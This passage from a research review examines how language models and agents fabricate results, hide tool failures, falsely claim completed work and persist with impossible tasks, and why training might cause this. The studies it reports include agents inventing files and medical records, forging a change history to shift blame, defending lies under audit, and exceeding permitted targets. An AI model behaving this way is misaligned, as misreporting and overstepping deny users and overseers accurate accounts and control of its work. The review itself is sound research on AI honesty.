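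The problem is also still common across a wider range of models. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 models coding requests that were impossible to fulfil. When the models produced something anyway, every model's most common result was a confident fabrication, with no sign that anything was wrong. In about a fifth of all failures, the code ran without errors and its only fault was a false claim about what it did.

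### After the challenge

Most of these tests grade a model's report on its task without then challenging it, so they can't show whether the model would defend a false claim as o3 did. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* includes a test that adds this challenge. The researchers gave a model a goal in its instructions, recorded whether it reported a false value, and then put it through an audit. With a strongly worded goal, GPT-5 reported a false value in 21% of runs and stood by it under audit in 18%, or about six in seven of the runs in which it lied. o3 reported a false value in only 1%.

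This reverses the order of the two models in OpenAI's tests. The reason for lying probably explains the difference. Apollo's instructions supplied a goal that a false report would serve, while Transluce's tester had only asked for a prime number. A model's readiness to defend a falsehood in one of these situations is therefore a poor predictor of what it will do in the other.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports how a newer model, Claude Fable 5, responded to a challenge. While working on a research paper, the model made three unsupported claims about the project, including what one of its program files did, and stated them as confidently as the figures it had taken from the results. The author challenged inconsistencies in the model's account and checked the source documents instead of trusting its assurances. Fable 5 then wrote, "I made up what rebuild_paper1a_strong.py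 does."

o3 never made so plain an admission about the prime. But the author could check Fable 5's statements against existing documents, whereas o3's program had left no record because none had run. Fable 5 also added that it had invented the statements "to sound complete". The files could confirm that the statements were false, but not that this was the reason. The explanation might itself be a plausible invention, even though the confession is accurate. This is one session, and the admission came only because the author was suspicious, a dependence that OpenAI has tried to reduce by training models to report their own shortcuts, as *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes.

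### A reason for a no, an excuse for a yes

Bea told Rose about her newspaper advertisement to explain why she was refusing an invitation to coffee. o3 offered the clipboard fault as an excuse to defend its claim that it had complied, since the tester didn't have the prime number o3 said it had generated.

Bea and o3 both blame circumstances. But Bea's circumstances prevented her from doing what Rose wanted, so Rose could stop expecting her. o3's excuse that it lost the result through a clipboard fault repeats its false claim that it can run code. A tester who believed the excuse would sensibly ask o3 to run the program again and copy the result more carefully.

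o3 could have given a truthful reason that was just as blameless as Bea's, namely that it had no code tool. In its first reply this would have cost nothing. By the time the tester found the divisor, the same statement would also have exposed the SymPy check as an invention. The excuse therefore responds to a problem that o3's earlier answers had created, and Bea had no such problem.

Neither Kendrick and Torreira nor Rossi and colleagues studied what people say when caught in a false claim, so their figures on human refusals don't cover this situation. People certainly make excuses when caught, but a fair comparison would need recordings of such moments.

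### Borrowed words and borrowed form

o3 has no fingers, laptop or clipboard. Programmers do, and they write about mistyped numbers and lost output all the time, so the content of the excuses almost certainly comes from human writing. Whether o3 also picked up a human way of organizing the conversation is harder to establish.

The testers produced much of the human-looking order of challenge, excuse and partial retreat. When someone asks why a number is wrong, an explanation is due, just as an answer is due after a request, and any explanation will come after the question. The hedges and prefaces that people add when an answer is awkward would be better evidence. If o3 used more of them before an admission than before a routine correction, that would suggest an inherited form. Transluce's counts cover what o3 claimed and don't include this comparison.

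A simpler explanation for the excuses is that o3 was keeping its story consistent. Once the conversation contains a statement that o3 ran a program, the most likely continuation is whatever someone who had run one would write next. Such a person would mention a typing error or a closed interpreter, and wouldn't say that the program had never existed. This would also explain why the excuses use human vocabulary.

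Inventions that don't resemble conversation fit this explanation well. The older Claude models produced fake tool results in the format that a machine would use. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) collects reported failures of coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands themselves. In one incident, an agent caused a crash and then invented a history of code changes that shifted the blame. A person might use a false record in the same way, but the record contains no "well", apology or claim of a typing mistake. The paper lists 53 incidents of forged evidence, such as fake logs, and 86 of unsupported claims to have done or investigated something. Like Transluce's clusters, these are collected cases and don't give a rate. They do show that a model can defend a false claim without imitating the way people talk.

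## Agents that carry on with tasks they cannot complete

Transluce's testers could question each of o3's claims as it appeared. An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, calling tools and reading what they return. Many users see only its final report, so they can't question its claims along the way. If the task needs a tool that the agent doesn't have, the agent can report this at the start or carry on and report a result anyway.

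Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, measured how often agents carry on with tasks they cannot complete. They had GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 attempt tasks from four public benchmarks. They then took the tasks that all three models completed and removed the tools that every successful run had used. For example, if every successful run of a payment task had called the same payment tool, they removed that tool. This produced 1,036 tasks. Two people checked 283 of them and judged 94.7% to be impossible with the remaining tools.

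### How often agents fail to stop

The researchers told each model to judge whether a task was feasible before starting, and to answer with an explicit STOP if it wasn't. Their main measure is the False Continue Rate, the share of infeasible tasks on which the model carries on:

FCR = P(*ŷ* = feasible | *y* = infeasible)

Here *y* is the true status of the task and *ŷ* is the model's decision. The table's last column compares how many tokens (chunks of text) a model used when it carried on and failed with how many it used when it stopped.

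| Model | False Continue Rate | Success on original tasks | Tokens, failing ÷ stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 51.1% | 4.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 50.1% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.7% | 59.0% | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48.9% | 59.2% | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 59.6% | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.4% | 56.5% | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 57.8% | 58.0% | 3.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 61.1% | 58.4% | 3.4 |
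| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.9% | 57.9% | 5.0 |

A model that always stopped would have a False Continue Rate of zero but complete no tasks. The two models with the lowest rates also completed the fewest original tasks, so they may just be more likely to stop on any task. The token ratios also need some caution because they compare different tasks. The tasks on which a model misses the problem may be longer and would have used more tokens anyway.

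An agent can also be counted as falsely continuing without reporting anything false, because the measure is based only on whether the reply contains a STOP, and some replies without one are still informative. With reasoning switched on, the largest Qwen model sometimes suggested outside services the user could try. Llama 3.1 405B tended to offer partial answers or conditional suggestions where the 70B version refused outright. Karen likewise refused Vicky without saying "no", and a strict search for refusals would have missed it.

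The paper also lists how many infeasible tasks each model "correctly completed". For all nine models, this count equals the number of tasks on which the model failed to stop. The same runs can't all have failed and succeeded, so the counts don't support the paper's suggestion that models had memorized answers from the public benchmarks.

The most useful result comes from splitting the work between two models, a planner that lists what the task requires and an executor that calls the tools. Qwen3.5-122B carried on with 57.8% of infeasible tasks when working alone. When it planned for GPT-OSS-120B, the rate fell to 2.6%. Changing the executor made little difference. Cheng and colleagues suggest that having to list the required capabilities reveals which one is missing. If so, the model could already recognize the gap when working alone but usually didn't check for it. But planners may just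 be more cautious, and ruling that out would require knowing how often the pair also stopped on feasible tasks.

### Guesses, substitutes and invented files

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, studied what agents report when they carry on with a task they cannot complete. They gave 11 models 200 tasks in which a tool was broken or missing, or the source didn't contain what the user needed. The instructions never encouraged the agents to lie. If an agent guessed or made something up but disclosed it, even by a hint inside an invented file, the researchers counted the response as honest.

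| What was wrong | What the researchers counted | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| File-reading tool broken | Doesn't report the failure | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| File lacks the information | Doesn't report the gap | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| File unreadable, similar file nearby | Uses the other file without saying so | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
| No download tool | Doesn't report the failure | 72.0% | 30–97.5% |
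| No download tool | Invents the file | 22.3% | 5–42.5% |
| File doesn't exist online | Doesn't report the failure | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |
| File doesn't exist online | Invents the file | 45.0% | 0–70% |

Sometimes the agents guessed. One needed a patient's dose of Xarelto, a blood thinner. Its log recorded "Dose found: None", but it picked a number and gave a plausible explanation for it. Others simulated a result, or answered from a different document while implying they had used the one the user named. In the worst cases, an agent wrote an entire medical record or policy report, saved it under the requested filename, and then analysed the fabricated file as if it had downloaded it.

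GPT-5 often wrote a substitute file when the real one didn't exist, but it scored zero for invention on those tasks because it always labelled the file as synthetic. When the reading tool was broken, however, it did not disclose the failure in 62.5% of cases. GPT-5 was also the judge for the whole study, including its own replies.

The paper's abstract calls the effect of prompting limited, but its figures show a large effect. When the researchers told three of the models not to guess and to report anything abnormal, deceptive replies on file-reading tasks fell from 64% to 25% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 83% to 50% for Kimi K2, and from 78% to 30% for GLM-4.5. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, reused these tasks with smaller models and also found a sizeable drop, from 73.6% to 33.1% for Qwen3-8B, when they instructed the model to report limitations. Users still can't rely on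 the reports if they have to ask for honesty and get a false report a quarter to half of the time anyway.

Dropping the required answer format helped nearly as much. Many tasks, for example, required the agent to reply with one option from a list, which left no obvious place to mention a broken tool. The three models hid the problem in 48% to 73% of cases without such requirements, compared with 88% to 95% with them. GPT-5.2 also failed more often with missing images when the prompt required a particular answer format.

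An agent that carries on with a task it cannot complete can exceed its permissions as well as make things up. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes a test of whether models facing a difficult or impossible task go beyond the target they have permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The test doesn't measure whether agents that stay within their permissions misreport their results.

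### Work the agent could have finished

In the tasks so far, something blocked the agent. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on tasks with no such obstacle. The models had to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs. Every file was available, and each collection was small enough for the models to take in at once. The researchers then compared each agent's final report with the record of which files it had opened.

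In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched, even by a lenient standard that counted a file as touched if the agent saw a single distinctive line of it. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap, although the prompt had asked it to explain how it had scoped its review. It admitted the gap in the other 19.6%. The table gives results for six of the models.

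| Model | Touched every file | Admitted a gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 10% | 5% | 42% |

Grok rarely made an explicit false claim but often failed to mention the gap, whereas the Claude models nearly always either admitted it or claimed to have done a full review. Counting only explicit false claims would therefore make Grok look much more honest than it was.

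Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more (77%), but their users knew that the review was partial.

These rates don't apply to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and scattered the evidence because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined the scenarios mainly on Claude Opus. These also aren't cases of inability, since the agent could have opened the remaining files. An honest report would have been "I didn't read all of them", which reflects worse on the speaker than "I can't".

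### Not noticing and not telling

An agent may give a false report because it never noticed that something was missing, or because it noticed and left the problem out. The user receives the same report either way, but the remedies differ. The first case calls for better checks, and the second for giving the agent a reason or an opportunity to mention the problem.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the moment of decision in *MIRAGE-Bench*. They froze agents' work at points where the instructions, the history or the screen already showed the problem, and asked various models for the next step. Another model judged both the action and the reasoning written before it. In one case, the agent has asked a colleague, Huang Jie, for a meeting's attendee list, and he asks which department organized the meeting. Nothing the agent has seen contains the answer. DeepSeek's chat model reasoned that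 it would "provide this information" and told him it was Engineering. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that it didn't have the answer and asked its user.

DeepSeek's reasoning shows no sign that it noticed a gap and decided to hide it, so it seems to have missed the limit altogether. However, the benchmark's overall scores don't distinguish missing a limit from hiding it, because an invented answer scores zero regardless of the reasoning. When users asked for something the environment made impossible, the models, which are now old, invented something in 35% to 65% of cases. Some others kept searching without inventing anything or reporting the problem.

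Written reasoning can also leave things out, so stronger evidence comes from changing how visible the failure is. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash look up values, such as an account balance, with a tool that never returned a usable one. When the tool reported an error, the model never misrepresented what had happened. When the tool reported success, the model misrepresented what had happened in 45.3% of cases if the value was blanked out and 23.3% if it was garbled. If the model had been covering up failures, it should have covered up the reported errors too.

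The 45.3% figure somewhat overstates the harm, because some of the replies counted as fabrications are bad but would not mislead a customer. The researchers counted a reply as a fabrication if it passed on the tool's garbled output as the answer, as in "The current balance is #Zx!!".

Other studies also find that agents miss problems that aren't obvious. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, inserted faults into the tools of six models. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% with a plausible wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of trials without an inserted fault, partly because the test environments produce some errors of their own. Models with reasoning switched on noticed problems slightly less often than their counterparts without it. In *AgentPerturb* (2026), researchers altered the inputs to DeepSeek-V4-Flash and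 read 30 failed runs. In 27 of them, the agent never said that anything might be wrong.

Agents can also overlook their own omissions. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded to one copy of the project, but the request it was meant to update tracked a different one. A programmer in a hurry could easily make the same mistake.

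Failure to notice can't explain everything, though. Guo and colleagues' broken tools returned error messages, and most agents still didn't mention them. It is also hard to explain why an agent would write a file itself and present it as the download unless it had noticed that the download failed. The "Dose found: None" line is weaker evidence. Guo and colleagues read it as a sign of awareness, but it may only be the output of a search program that the agent had written.

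The demands of the prompt probably help explain why error messages produced honest reports in one study and silence in the other. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed six models a failed tool call and asked for a reply. The models claimed success in 22.8% of replies, with rates of 34% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 25% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Among the first three models tested, nearly all of the false claims came from prompts that forced a choice between answers or pressed the model to conceal the failure. Prompts that forced a choice produced false claims 85% of the time, and neutral prompts almost never did. The prompts described different tasks, so the wording may not account for the whole difference. But the pattern fits what happened when Guo and colleagues removed their format requirements, and it suggests that many models leave out a visible failure when the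 reply has no place for it.

Models give fewer misleading replies when the reply format includes a place to report failure. Sethi and colleagues required the model to begin with a line stating whether the retrieval was OK or FAILED, which cut misleading replies from 14.1% to 0.9%. When Zhu and colleagues required separate fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action, false claims of success fell to 0.8%. These results don't settle which explanation is right, because a required field makes a model check for a failure as well as report it.

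Xu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity to predict whether the final report would be misleading. Given one misleading and one honest run, it ranked the misleading one as riskier more than 90% of the time, and it could often detect the risk before the agent wrote its report. But all the misleading runs came from tasks with obstacles, while many of the honest ones came from tasks where everything worked. The classifier may partly have detected the obstacle, so its accuracy doesn't establish that the model knew its report would be misleading. Xu and colleagues decline to call the misleading reports deception, because they don't think an agent's recorded actions can reveal an intention.

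A more direct check would be to stop an agent just before its final report, copy it, and ask the copy whether it opened the file. If the copy answers no and the original reports success, the model had the fact available and left it out. If the copy also answers yes, the agent probably did not detect the failure. The question itself could prompt the copy to look again, so the researcher would also need to test how often a neutral question, such as "What have you done so far?", produces the same admission.

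### A report with no "well" in it

Bea's "well" warned Rose that a refusal was coming, but an agent's "Done" or "All tasks complete" gives the user no such warning, and even a reader looking for failure can miss it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that language models used as judges took a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished. In one benchmark of everyday app tasks, false claims of success made up 75.8% of the failures among agents that explicitly signal completion. The record of an agent's actions was a better guide to whether it had succeeded than the wording of its closing message.

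Sethi and colleagues' data include some replies closer to Bea's no-fault account. Occasionally the model withheld a value and blamed a limit that didn't exist. For example, it said "I am not able to access account balances" when the tool could access balances but had returned nonsense. Such replies never exceeded 2% for requests the tool was designed to serve, and invented values were far more common.

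People also hide failures, especially from a boss. Guo and colleagues took the word "upward" from research on organizations, where scholars have studied since at least the 1970s how subordinates distort what they tell their superiors. Employees conceal bad results to protect their image or avoid punishment. In some ways, this behavior is a better match for these agents than anything in the telephone calls.

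Concealing a failure, however, differs from the pattern that conversation analysts describe. Bea was answering an invitation before anyone had relied on her, whereas an employee who conceals a failure has already accepted the job and is now reporting on it. Human cover-ups therefore can't support the claim that models inherit human ways of refusing. If models did inherit them, they would give a visible, softened no, while a model that copied human cover-ups would give no sign at all.

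The comparison with employees also holds only if the agent knows it has failed, since people can't protect their image by hiding a failure they don't know about. The model that passed on a blanked-out value as a balance is more like a clerk who copies down a figure without reading it.

If agents conceal the failures they notice for the same reasons employees do, they should conceal more when failure has worse consequences for them. Xu and colleagues came close to testing this when they urged agents to finish the task and not give up. Misleading reports rose from 73.6% to 80.9% for Qwen3-8B and stayed at 57.9% for Gemma 3 12B. But encouragement to persist isn't a threat, and it may only have led the agents to try more workarounds. A better test would keep the task and the broken tool the same and vary only whether the report goes to a manager who will replace the agent if it fails or to a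 technician who is waiting to repair the tool.

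## Pretraining or later training: what could produce the behaviour

An agent that invents a file and a chatbot that apologizes before declining may have learned to do so at different stages of training. OpenAI wrote down how it wanted refusals to sound, but no developer asks for empty promises or invented results. There are four plausible explanations for why models produce them anyway.

Models may learn to refuse the way people do from pretraining text, which contains many refusals in letters, novels and forum threads. If so, a base model should already delay and soften its refusals, and later training should only preserve or weaken the habit. Policy refusals and inability statements should both show it, because people say "I can't" in both cases.

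Preference tuning may reward answers that please raters. A rater who sees only the text of two replies may well prefer "I'll remind you tomorrow" to "I can't set reminders", although neither leads to a reminder. If so, a tuned model should decline, hedge and ask questions less often than its base version.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning may reward guessing. If a training task rewards only correct results, a model sometimes gets a reward for guessing but never for admitting that it can't do the task. Reasoning models, which get a lot of this training, should then make more false claims than comparable models without it.

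Alternatively, the model may lack information about its own limits. If nothing in the model represents the fact that it can't make phone calls, it will agree to call the restaurant in the same tone in which it agrees to write a poem. In that case it isn't disguising a refusal, and telling it what it can't do should largely solve the problem.

| Explanation | Base model compared with tuned model | Where the behaviour should be strongest |
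|---|---|---|
| Copying people | Base model softens refusals at least as much | Requests that resemble ordinary human talk |
| Pleasing raters | Tuned model declines, hedges and asks less | Claims that a rater can't check |
| Guessing for reward | False results increase after outcome-based training | Tasks that resemble graded problems |
| Not knowing limits | Both make the same mistakes until told the facts | Limits that nothing in the prompt reveals |

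The false promises and reports in the earlier studies are evidence against copying, but all three of the other explanations predict them. The causes can also combine. A model might first promise a reminder out of ignorance, and preference tuning might then make such promises more common because raters liked them.

### Questions and acknowledgements before and after tuning

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, compared models at different stages of training with people. They studied grounding, the work people do in conversation to make sure they understand each other. They took 100 conversations from each of three collections: emotional support, English lessons in a chatroom, and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. At each turn of the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write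 the next message. GPT-4 then labelled the human and model messages for three acts:

- a clarifying question, which checks what the other person meant
- a follow-up question, which asks for more
- an acknowledgement, such as "I see".

In one conversation, someone leaving for a new job is sad because their friends at work are upset about it. The human supporter asks, "Are you happy about the new position?" GPT-3.5 sympathizes and then gives advice.

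| Share of messages (people / GPT-3.5) | Follow-up question | Acknowledgement | Clarifying question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 27.9% / 10.8% | 12.9% / 1.1% | 3.1% / 0% |
| English lessons | 12.0% / 11.6% | 16.6% / 5.7% | 3.8% / 0.6% |
| Charity | 8.2% / 1.7% | 6.1% / 1.8% | 0.3% / 0% |

The paper reports an average shortfall of 77.5%, but the rates in its table give about 73%. For follow-up questions, they give 48%, not the 64% stated in the text. In the English lessons, GPT-3.5 asked nearly as many follow-up questions as the teachers. The gap in acknowledgements is partly due to message length, because a message counted as an acknowledgement only if it did nothing else. A reply that said "I understand" and then gave three sentences of advice did not count.

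To find out where the gap comes from, the researchers ran the emotional-support test on several versions of Llama 7B, an open model. Two were tuned on human preference ratings, one with DPO, which trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, and the other with PPO, which uses a separate model to score its answers.

| | Follow-up question | Acknowledgement | Clarifying question |
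|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.9% | 12.9% | 3.1% |
| Base model | 15.6% | 15.3% | 3.0% |
| After sample answers | 15.2% | 16.7% | 2.2% |
| After sample answers and DPO | 11.2% | 16.1% | 2.1% |
| After sample answers and PPO | 12.1% | 14.1% | 2.6% |

Preference tuning cut follow-up questions by a fifth to a quarter. The evidence that it also cut clarifying questions, which are closer to Jim's "What gun", is much weaker. Most of the drop in clarifying questions came earlier, when the model was trained on sample answers, and the PPO version produced slightly more of them than the version before it. The differences in clarifying questions are all under one percentage point, while the margin of error on the human rate alone is 1.2 points.

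According to the abstract, training on preference data reduced grounding acts. In a second experiment, with the open model Mistral 7B, only follow-up questions became less frequent. DPO raised acknowledgements from 12.1% to 19.1% and clarifying questions from 0.5% to 0.9%. Agreement with people about where these acts belong fell in both experiments. For clarifying questions in the Llama models, Cohen's kappa dropped from 0.14 to 0.05 with DPO and to 0.07 with PPO. Two human counsellors given the same conversations reached 0.48, though that figure is based on only four clarifying questions.

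Base Llama asked clarifying questions about as often as people, as we would expect if it were copying them, but seldom at the same points. It seems to have learned the frequency of these questions from pretraining better than their timing. Instructing GPT-3.5 to ask questions raised its follow-up questions from 11% to 42% of messages, well above the human rate, but it still agreed poorly with people on when to ask them.

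The preference data used for Mistral may be one reason for the change. Questions appeared in 13.8% of the preferred answers and 18.4% of the rejected ones. An AI system rated the answers, so these figures don't show that people dislike being asked questions. Shaikh and colleagues call such questions "dispreferred", meaning only that the rater chose answers containing them less often.

None of the supporters, teachers or persuaders had been asked for something impossible. The study measures how readily a model checks before it answers, so it provides little evidence about whether the model uses questions to delay a refusal.

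### Later studies of the same gap

The models in that study are now outdated, and later work has confirmed the gap more clearly than its cause. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) examined logs of real conversations and found that assistants seldom asked for clarification, and did so significantly less often than users had to correct misunderstandings afterwards. When the helper was a person, users rarely needed to rephrase (4%) or correct (3%).

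*Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026) tested models that take images and text, using a game in which a listener works out what a speaker is describing. One of them, Qwen-72B, was overconfident, and its requests for clarification didn't match its uncertainty. This result is harder to interpret because people almost never asked about ambiguous references in the Minecraft comparison by Madge and colleagues.

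*Is That Clear?* (2026) still relies on the 2023 result to state that models ask and acknowledge far less than people. It adds that simply training models to ask more carries a risk, because users who have answered a clarifying question may feel understood and check the next answer less carefully, even if it is wrong. None of these studies repeats the comparison between a base model and its tuned versions, so the evidence for the effect of preference tuning still comes from small models from 2023.

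### Raters and expressions of doubt

Hedging gives a second comparison between training stages. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave nine models multiple-choice exam questions. Without special instructions, only about 5% of answers expressed any certainty or doubt. When prompted to express their confidence, most models used phrases like "I'm certain" more often than phrases like "I'm not sure", and 47% of the answers marked as certain were wrong.

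The base versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA-2, and a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on sample answers but not yet on preferences, expressed doubt more often than certainty. The preference-tuned versions expressed certainty more often than doubt, which suggests that preference tuning caused the change.

To see what the tuning rewards, the researchers then tested an open reward model, which is trained on raters' choices and scores answers during tuning. They had it score replies to questions about capital cities. Plain openings averaged 4.03, those expressing certainty 0.82, and those expressing doubt −1.86. The replies broke off before naming a city, as in "I think it's", so the model was scoring fragments that no user would receive.

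The raters' own choices show a much smaller bias. In the comparisons used to train that reward model, expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, so about 53 of every 100 doubtful texts were rejected. Raters may also have been rejecting mistakes. In the exam test, only 32% of the doubtful answers were right, compared with 53% of the certain ones, so a rater who cared only about accuracy would also reject doubtful answers more often. One of the four datasets has "Synthetic" in its name, so some of the choices may not have been made by humans.

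A bias against expressing doubt would help explain why the 16 models in the study of harmful prompts apparently never hedged. It could also make a false promise more harmful. In a trivia game that Zhou and colleagues ran with 25 people, players relied on plain answers, which expressed neither certainty nor doubt, nearly 90% of the time. That was about as often as they relied on answers marked as certain. When an answer expressed doubt, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time. A user will probably rely on a plain "I'll remind you tomorrow" too.

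None of this shows that raters reward the promise itself. A direct test would be to have them choose between "I'll remind you tomorrow" and "I can't set reminders, but your phone can", first from the text alone and then with a log showing that no reminder exists. If they preferred the promise only without the log, they would be rewarding a claim they couldn't check.

### A test where "I don't know" scores zero

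Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing earns on average

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

and "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero, even for a stranger's birthday, where a blind guess is right about once in 365 tries.

If two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the other 40, the one that always guesses can expect 70 points and 30 wrong answers. The one that answers "I don't know" to those 40 gives no wrong answers but ranks lower, with 60 points.

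Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that under such scoring "I don't know" is never the best response, whatever the model's beliefs about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked gave no credit for it. One of the nine was SWE-bench, in which a model repairs software and is scored only on whether the repaired program passes its tests. An agent that reports it couldn't find the fault scores the same as one that submits a useless repair.

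Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report a real example in their later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. But o4-mini answers nearly every question and gets more than three-quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors. A developer choosing between them on accuracy alone would choose o4-mini.

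This argument about incentives shows what a developer selects for by optimising for such scores. The same calculation applies to any training reward with the same structure, but the argument doesn't show what rewards a particular model received. Some companies have also changed the incentive by rewarding models for abstaining.

The argument doesn't extend directly to inability. If a task is truly impossible, *p* is zero, and a fabricated result scores the same as an admission. Training could still teach the model to fabricate if the grader sometimes accepts a convincing fake, which raises *p* above zero. Kalai and colleagues note that language models used as graders do occasionally mark bluffs as correct. The model could also learn from thousands of tasks that can be done that it should always hand in something, and do the same when a tool it needs is missing. This could happen even if the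 grader makes no mistakes, provided training includes too few impossible tasks.

### Transluce's hypotheses about o3

Transluce suggested several possible reasons why OpenAI's o-series reasoning models more often claimed to have run code than its GPT models did. Some apply to any chatbot, such as errors left over from pretraining and a tendency to agree with users, but two are specific to the o-series.

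One possible cause is outcome-based reinforcement learning. Transluce suggested that it may have rewarded o3 for imitating a code tool, as well as for guessing blindly. Writing out an imaginary program run could help a model reach the right answer on some problems. The habit would then persist in conversations where a user mistakes the imaginary run for a real one. Under this hypothesis, the habit began as a way to solve problems, not as a way to hide that the model couldn't run code.

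The other factor is that the o-series models could not see their private reasoning from earlier turns. When the tester asked how o3 had found its prime number, o3 no longer had the reasoning that produced the number. It could either say so or write a plausible account, and training would rarely have rewarded it for saying so.

These hypotheses lead to different predictions. Keeping the earlier reasoning in the conversation should reduce invented explanations on later turns, but it can't prevent a false claim in the first reply. Changing the reward should affect both kinds of error. Transluce couldn't retrain o3 to test this. GPT-5 improved on o3 after training that rewarded admissions, which fits the reward hypothesis, but the two models differed in many other ways.

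### The default "can't answer"

Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it detects a limit. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku that is on by default and leads the model to say that it lacks the information to answer. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates features (patterns of internal activity that represent a concept) for known names, which switch the mechanism off, and the model answers. When the question is about "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name, the mechanism stays on and the model declines.

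To test this, the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, and the model fairly consistently claimed that Batkin plays chess. The same mistake can happen without intervention when the model recognizes a name but has no other information about the person, because recognition switches off the refusal and the model then has to produce something.

The default is part of the assistant that later training created. Outside the chat format, the same model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". But pretraining apparently supplied the signal that the model doesn't know something, and chat training connected that signal to a refusal. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) reports directions in a model's internal activity that indicate whether it recognizes a person or a film. The researchers found these directions with tools trained on the base model, and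 the same directions could make the chat model refuse questions about famous names or invent facts about unknown ones.

So the fourth explanation can't be right in general, because models do carry some information about what they don't know. For tools and memory it is more plausible. Kalai and colleagues show that even error-free pretraining text leads a base model to make errors about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. In their simplified setting,

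rate of false answers ≳ share of training facts that appear exactly once.

The number of facts that appear only once in the training text can be used to estimate how many the model has never seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. But Kalai and colleagues list politeness, along with grammar and spelling, among the patterns a model can learn reliably. Whether a particular chatbot can set a reminder is more like a birthday, because a developer decides it after pretraining and the model can't learn it from the pretraining text. That would explain how a model can learn human manners well and still be wrong about which tools it has.

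Familiar requests, such as "Remember that I'm allergic to shellfish", might also switch off the refusal, as familiar names do, but Anthropic didn't trace such a request. A researcher could check whether the "can't answer" features are active when a model without tools promises a reminder. If they are active, something else has overridden them, possibly as a result of preference tuning. If they are inactive, the model probably hasn't detected that it can't send a reminder.

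Other results from Anthropic are relevant to o3's stories. Claude sometimes claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number when the researchers could find no trace of a calculation. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, although it had computed the sum differently. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote. That would mean it copied how people describe their work, which requires no reluctance to say no. The researchers' method captures only part of what happens inside the model, even on short prompts, so failing to find a trace is weaker evidence than finding one they can alter.

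Even a model that registers its uncertainty may not act on it well. In a further experiment, Kalai and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 how much credit they would get for abstaining on SimpleQA. This removed the incentive to guess, but the models remained overconfident. They abstained more as the credit rose, but not enough. When abstaining earned 75% of the credit for a right answer, each model would have scored higher by never answering, because fewer than three-quarters of the answers it gave were right.

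### The comparison that is missing

No published study appears to have given the same impossible requests to a base model and its tuned version. The closest comparisons are by Shaikh and colleagues, who used conversations in which nobody needed to decline, and by Zhou and colleagues, who used exam questions that had answers. Kim and Kim started from base models but tested them only after training them on refusals.

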